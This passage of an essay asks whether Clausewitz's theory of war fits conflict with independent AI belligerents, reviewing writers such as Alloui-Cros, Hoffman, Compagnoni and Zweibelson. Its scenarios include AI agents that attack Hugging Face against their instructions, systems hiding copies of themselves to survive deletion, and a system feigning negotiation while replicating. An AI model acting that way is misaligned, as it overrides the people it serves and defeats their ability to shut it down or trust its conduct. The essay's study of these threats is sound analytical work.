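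The agents that kept a strait closed after their state had collapsed are harder to fit into Clausewitz's theory than into the law. Under the Limaj ruling, it would not matter that nobody could change their purpose. If they had a working chain of command and kept sinking ships, the main obstacle to classifying the violence as an armed conflict would be that the agents were not human.

Neither approach makes it easy to say when a fight with a rogue AI has ended. The ICTY held in Tadić that, in an internal conflict, the law of armed conflict applies until the parties reach a peaceful settlement. Clausewitz similarly thought that a war was not over until the enemy's government signed a peace or its people submitted. If people set out to delete every copy of an AI system, there would be nobody left to settle with, and one hidden copy could start the fighting again. Governments might have to declare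 the fight over the way health officials declare an epidemic over, once enough time has passed without a new case.

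## Should Clausewitz's theory be kept, extended or replaced?

A fight against an AI system that can hide copies of itself might never clearly end, and military writers disagree about how much of Clausewitz's theory would still apply to such an enemy. Some would keep the theory as it is. Compagnoni would add a part on wars waged by AGI, and the military theorist Ben Zweibelson thinks war could become something people cannot understand.

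Most of these writers distinguish the nature of war, which is whatever makes it war, from its character, which is how people fight in a particular period. Gunpowder changed the character of war, and AI is changing it again. The dispute is about whether AI could also change the nature of war.

### War as a human activity

Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues that AI is like earlier military inventions such as guns and nuclear weapons, which transformed fighting but left politics, passion and uncertainty as important as before. He thinks nuclear weapons made human judgement more important, as the Cuban missile crisis suggests. Weapons that act without a person are not new either, since landmines do that.

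Alloui-Cros sees something new in AI's ability to help people think. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by itself, combined familiar principles in ways nobody had tried, and strong players improved by studying its games. A general could use a similar system to suggest plans. But he expects AI systems to remain limited, because an enemy who works out a machine's rules can predict what it will do, while a more flexible machine makes more mistakes and is harder to control.

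His deeper argument is that war begins with dissent and depends on the will to resist. He writes that an AI system "cannot conceive what dissent is". He therefore thinks people can't hand war over to machines, however much of the practical work the machines do.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face make this harder to believe. Many noted that their instructions did not allow the attack but joined it anyway, and a few refused to join them. The agents may not have understood dissent as a person does, but a belligerent only has to oppose someone else's will, not understand the concept of opposition.

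Alloui-Cros's conclusion that AI does not change the nature of war also applies only "as long as humans remain in control" and can reject what the machine proposes. An independent AI belligerent is by definition not under human control, so his argument doesn't cover one. This was a reasonable limit in 2022, when he was writing mainly about systems that excel at a single task, and Compagnoni accepts that he was probably right about those systems.

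Alloui-Cros does look briefly at more general AI. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars start when rivals misjudge their relative power, and Alloui-Cros reasons that a very capable system would misjudge less and might see no point in fighting. But two sides that agree exactly about their relative strength can still go to war if one is about to become much stronger.

Other writers make the same assumption about control less explicitly. An article on the Australian defence site The Forge says that war "fundamentally remains a human endeavour" and uses this to reject the idea that AI will replace generals. A writer in Small Wars Journal says that nobody can yet model the effects of superintelligence, then assumes that such systems will stay aligned and so would fight much as an advanced AGI would. That assumption is sensible in an article about how armies might use AI, but it excludes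 the enemy that would test Clausewitz's theory, a misaligned AI.

### How much would have to change?

Frank Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer, also expects the theory to survive, but he takes the possible changes more seriously. In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), he ranks autonomous machines with the mass armies of the French Revolution and the invention of nuclear weapons, and works through what they might do to each part of Clausewitz's trinity.

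People may care less about a war that robots fight for them, so governments might start wars more readily and keep them going longer. Machines don't tire or panic, which removes some of the accidents of war, but they break down, learn the wrong lessons and interact in ways nobody planned. Hoffman's most serious worry is about policy. If an attack leaves only microseconds to respond, leaders have to delegate the response to a machine, and he asks whether that would weaken political direction or eliminate it. One possible effect he lists is that political control "may degrade if self-learning robots act independently".

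He still concludes that politically directed violence will continue as long as people direct wars, write the code, and deploy and maintain the machines. Of these conditions, only human direction really matters. People developed the models that attacked Hugging Face and ran the computers those models used, but nobody directed the attack.

Hoffman also asks whether scholars set too high a standard by waiting for one part of the trinity to vanish before they accept that war's nature has changed. He quotes Antulio Echevarria, who thinks new weapons can increase or reduce violence and uncertainty but will probably never eliminate them. In the usual English translation, Clausewitz compares war to a chameleon that "slightly adapts its characteristics" to each case. Hoffman prefers a version based on Werner Hahlweg's German edition, in which war alters its *nature* somewhat each time. If that is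 what Clausewitz meant, he didn't claim that war's nature never changes, although some of his followers do.

Hoffman has since moved towards extending the theory. In *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he described war's nature as "largely enduring" but "not immutable". He suggested that machine reasoning might, decades from now, deserve recognition as a new element in war. In *The Pentagonian Test* (2026), he proposes expanding the theory and considers the role of economics and technology.

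It's not obvious that machine reasoning needs to be a fourth element in Clausewitz's trinity. It adds to a general's skill when the machine calculates on the general's behalf, and it does what policy does for a state when the machine calculates for its own ends. In his earlier article, Hoffman mentions the idea of war as a clash between two trinities, one on each side, which seems to fit an independent AI belligerent better than a fourth element would. The AI system would bring its own policy and exposure to chance, and perhaps something like passion.

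A more drastic way to protect the theory is to make it true by definition. Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that if the nature of war were transformed, "war ceases to be war" and becomes something else. No event could prove this claim wrong. It also doesn't settle whether a fight with an AI system would be a war, so somebody would still have to check what goals the system pursues and whether it reacts to its opponents.

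Defenders of Clausewitz could strengthen their case by giving up the claim that war is essentially human. They could say that his theory is about opponents who use force for a purpose, and that an AI system that did so would be a new kind of belligerent, as the revolutionary French nation was in 1793. This position would keep nearly everything in *On War* and wouldn't depend on claims about what machines can never do.

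### A separate theory of "AGI-war"

Compagnoni complains that Alloui-Cros did not consider AGI. He is interested in what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the singularity, a point after which the past no longer helps predict the future. He rejects some people's conclusion that studying what comes next is useless because AGI will destroy humanity. If nobody can know what the new world will be like, he argues, nobody can know that it will be fatal. He also expects early signs of that world, which scholars could study.

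Like Hoffman, Compagnoni takes the trinity one part at a time. He expects chance to shrink the most, since an AGI with near-perfect knowledge would meet so little friction. It would have little need for the talent Clausewitz admired in great commanders, judging well when much is unknown. Human approval would only slow it down. He quotes Martin van Creveld, who thought fighting makes no sense when it can "neither serve as a test nor be experienced as fun".

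He worries most about policy when people control a super-intelligent system that is not conscious. If each government knows that the other's system will attack without pause, each must prepare to defend itself in the same way, and violence could grow without anyone deciding that it should. Programmers could build in political limits beforehand, but governments would have less say once the fighting had begun. He assumes that a conscious AGI, by contrast, would always control its own forces and could restrain them.

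Compagnoni argues, surprisingly, that even a perfectly rational machine could have passion. He imagines an AGI that lives in constant fear of people, and calls its fear a "hyper-rational passion". This fear could produce both hostile feelings and hostile intentions, and might lead the AGI to exterminate people while fully aware of what it was doing. He concludes that one or two parts of Clausewitz's trinity could collapse in extreme cases and that "only passion might remain a constant element".

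This depends on calling the AGI's fear a passion. Clausewitz described passion as a blind natural force, and fear based on an accurate estimate of threats is hardly blind. It looks more like what Compagnoni calls hostile intention, which he says is essentially political. If so, policy rather than passion survives in the AGI. Passion would more certainly survive among the people it attacked, who would be terrified and angry whatever the AGI felt.

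Compagnoni also takes his examples from different wars. Chance almost disappears in wars fought by AGIs with near-perfect knowledge, while policy weakens in wars where people command machines they can't keep up with. In a war that a conscious AGI waged for itself, policy would be secure by his own account. Friction would be very low but not absent. All three parts of the trinity would then be present, though in unusual proportions, which Clausewitz's theory allows.

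He concludes that AGI would not change the nature of human war, because an "AGI-war" would be a new kind of social interaction with its own nature. He qualifies this by adding that an AGI that took part in a human war could change that war's nature. His analysis of the trinity doesn't really show that AGI-war would have a separate nature, so he has to rely on his other argument, that people and AGIs might share too little understanding to have a social institution between them.

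But even if the nature of war stays the same, Clausewitz's theory may need a new part. Compagnoni's model is Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which the strategist Bernard Brodie said "usefully supplements Clausewitz" but does not help to supplant him. Kahn wrote about a kind of war that nobody had fought, and an *On AGI-War* would have to do the same. Nuclear strategists kept Clausewitz's idea that force serves policy and worked out what it meant when neither side could protect its cities. OpenAI compares the present with the start of the Cold War, when new weapons led to decades of work, "the creation of new disciplines" and several close calls.

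### What would make an AI system stop?

In a 2024 essay, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, wrote about the problems such a book would have to address. The essay, which Vandenbroeck reproduces as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers AI systems that become "practically independent" political, diplomatic and military actors. They think this would replace the balance of power with an unknown disequilibrium, partly because that balance has relied on the players being roughly equal.

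Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie suggest that machines with no idea of triumph or honour might never go to war and could instead divide territory by calculation. Or the machines might value an outcome so highly, and individual lives so little, that they start terrible wars of attrition. Territory alone seems unlikely to provoke them, though a threat to data centres could.

They also ask what would restrain an AI system that felt no pain, since belligerents have usually given in when they could no longer bear the suffering. Their example is a chess program that has never learned the rules for ending a game and so plays on to the last pawn.

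Clausewitz's theory can partly account for a machine that does not suffer. Such a machine could still weigh its losses against its purpose in fighting, if it valued something it was losing, such as computing power. The chess program is a different problem, because it can choose moves but has nothing to gain by winning. In Clausewitz's terms, it has a grammar, the rules for choosing moves, but no logic, the purpose those moves serve.

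Clausewitz's theory doesn't explain what counts as a sacrifice for a system that can restore its losses from a backup. It also can't explain how an enemy that exists in thousands of copies could prove that all of them had stopped fighting. An *On AGI-War* would need to explain both.

### Wars that people couldn't follow

Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, thinks additions of this kind would not be enough. He regards war as something people invented. Chimpanzees attack each other, but they have no strategies, laws or political systems. He dates the first wars to about the time of the first cities, some 10,000 years ago. Because people invented war, what counts as war depends on what they believe about it. A superior intelligence with other beliefs could create something we would not recognise.

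He describes the change through people's place in the decision "loop". A person in the loop approves what a weapon does, and a person on the loop supervises and can interrupt. As weapons get faster, people fall behind the loop and find out too late to intervene. Finally, they are under the loop, and something else decides for them. This could be a human so altered by technology that they are no longer human, or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at the head of a whole civilisation. Ordinary people might live under its protection or its oppression. If they opposed it, they would be as outmatched as people who fought modern rifles with spears.

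People invented both war and chess, and AlphaZero's games were still chess. Human players could study its moves and learn from them, even if they had never imagined them. But war, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) compares future war to a game in which the rules, board, pieces and players all change at once.

Bariiev, of the University of Warsaw, proposes his own replacement for Clausewitz's theory. He calls traditional warfare "Newtonian", associates it with Clausewitz, and would exclude Clausewitz from the virtual battlefields that he expects AI to design. Victory there would go to the side that kept its people and machines in "coherence", a term from quantum physics, while disrupting the enemy's. In plain terms, a force should stay coordinated and break up its opponent's coordination, which generals have always wanted to do. Bariiev also says that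 these virtual wars would have physical effects. If somebody fights them for those effects, they have a purpose, and his proposal replaces only how war is fought, which Clausewitz called its grammar.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) goes further than in his earlier article and shortens his timeline. In 2023 he placed superintelligence between about 2075 and 2100, but he now considers 2027 to 2030 the most dangerous years. He also proposes replacing the old philosophy of war with "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is belief about the end of the world, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport used the word for doctrines that expect a final great battle that ends all war. Zweibelson thinks the contest over AGI could be that battle.

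He expects it to be "phantasmal". An AGI could combine cyberattacks, financial collapse and convincing fabrications until a society no longer knew what was real, and its people might lose without realising they had been at war.

In one of his stories, set in 2030, China's AGI demonstrates its power by helping to seize Taiwan. Drones take off from Chinese ships, the island's infrastructure begins to fail, and almost overnight 80% of its people stop wanting to resist. Most of the others don't use certain social media or have much access to computers. Although the method is strange, the war is easy to understand, because China wants Taiwan and gets it by destroying the will to resist, which Clausewitz counted as half of an enemy's power of resistance.

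Zweibelson asks why an AGI would "limit itself to the ideas of a Prussian war theorist". It wouldn't have to for Clausewitz's theory to apply to it, because the theory describes how belligerents behave, including those who, like the Tartars, had never read him.

If an AGI's behaviour were completely unintelligible, techno-eschatology could not explain it any better than *On War* does, so it couldn't really replace Clausewitz's theory. Zweibelson says AGI will think in alien ways, but he also predicts that an AGI in California would try to eliminate a rival about to appear in Beijing. That prediction assumes a motive that any reader of Clausewitz would recognise.

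His warning is more useful as a limit on confidence. Officials might never work out how an AI system cut a city's power, but if the attacks stopped when they withdrew their engineers from a data centre, they could still learn something about its goals. If the AI system hid its effects as well as its methods, they would have no evidence to reason from. It would then be more accurate to say that the system had conquered them without a war than that war had changed.

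Zweibelson accepts that some "fusion" of existing military theory with his own may help. He would also keep Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist who taught that all warfare is deception and that the best general wins without a battle. But one side can deceive the other only if the other has beliefs and acts on them, so even phantasmal war retains part of Clausewitz's picture of two opponents.

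### The price of changing the concept

If people called every large disaster caused by AI a war, the word would stop being useful to a government. An official who hears that the country is at war expects an enemy who may respond to threats or offers, which are useless against an accident such as a gas leak. Goldstein's broad definition avoids this problem because it requires the parties to fight for some goal, but Wadiwel's, which counts a slaughterhouse as a battlefield, does not.

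A definition of war can also be too narrow. The founders of the Correlates of War project missed some colonial wars because they left some groups' deaths out of their count. Scholars who reserve the word "war" for human beings could make a similar mistake. If an AI system made demands and backed them with force, they might ignore two centuries of thought about escalation and peace-making.

Very little in *On War* depends on belligerents being human, so a theorist can drop that condition and keep nearly all of the theory. Without reciprocity and purpose, however, Clausewitz would have almost nothing to say about how a fight is likely to go.

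It is harder to judge what the theory would lose by dropping the requirement that a belligerent be a collective. A government at war has factions, and its enemies can hope that the faction that wants peace will win. Enemies of a single AI system, or of a thousand copies with identical goals, might have no such hope. A theorist who counted such an AI as a belligerent would have to give up or replace what Clausewitz says about the politics inside each side.

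Discarding the theory would do more harm, because people would lose the questions it raises as well as the answers it offers. The players in RAND's exercise asked about the rogue AI's motives, but a government that believed such an enemy was beyond understanding would have no reason to ask about them.

### Advice for a government

Writers who want to keep the theory give practical advice about control before any AI system goes to war. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS treats how people will keep control of war at machine speed as the fundamental question. Hoffman wants leaders to settle in advance what their forces may do when there is no time to ask. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) warns staff officers against relying too much on algorithms and numerical measures when they plan. This advice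 would make an independent AI belligerent less likely. Once one existed, the advice would give a government little help beyond a reminder to check whether some state was behind it.

Zweibelson also concentrates on prevention. He wants democracies to restrict exports of advanced chips, guard their laboratories against theft, and build essential computing centres on American soil. He thinks the United States might have to rush if it reached AGI only three to six months before China, but that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety. He discusses using weaker, trusted AI systems to watch stronger ones, and an international agreement like the one on nuclear weapons, but doubts that either would hold.

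These are measures by states against other states, and they follow the old theory closely. He suggests that some governments might strike first with nuclear weapons to stop a rival from reaching AGI, which is the logic of preventive war. His proposals also conflict with each other, because he admits that fear of losing the race encourages the recklessness he wants to prevent.

Extending the theory would give a government more options if prevention failed. Officials could use offers, such as sparing a data centre in return for the release of a seized factory, to find out what kind of enemy they faced. If several clear offers and threats changed nothing, officials would have reason to treat the agents as a hazard and concentrate on shutting them down. If the agents did respond, officials would start to learn what the agents valued and what they might accept.

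The test is risky because a data centre that officials spare still gives the agents computing power, and a capable system might pretend to bargain while copying itself elsewhere. Officials would therefore have to ask for concessions that are hard to fake, such as letting engineers into the factory to remove the machines.
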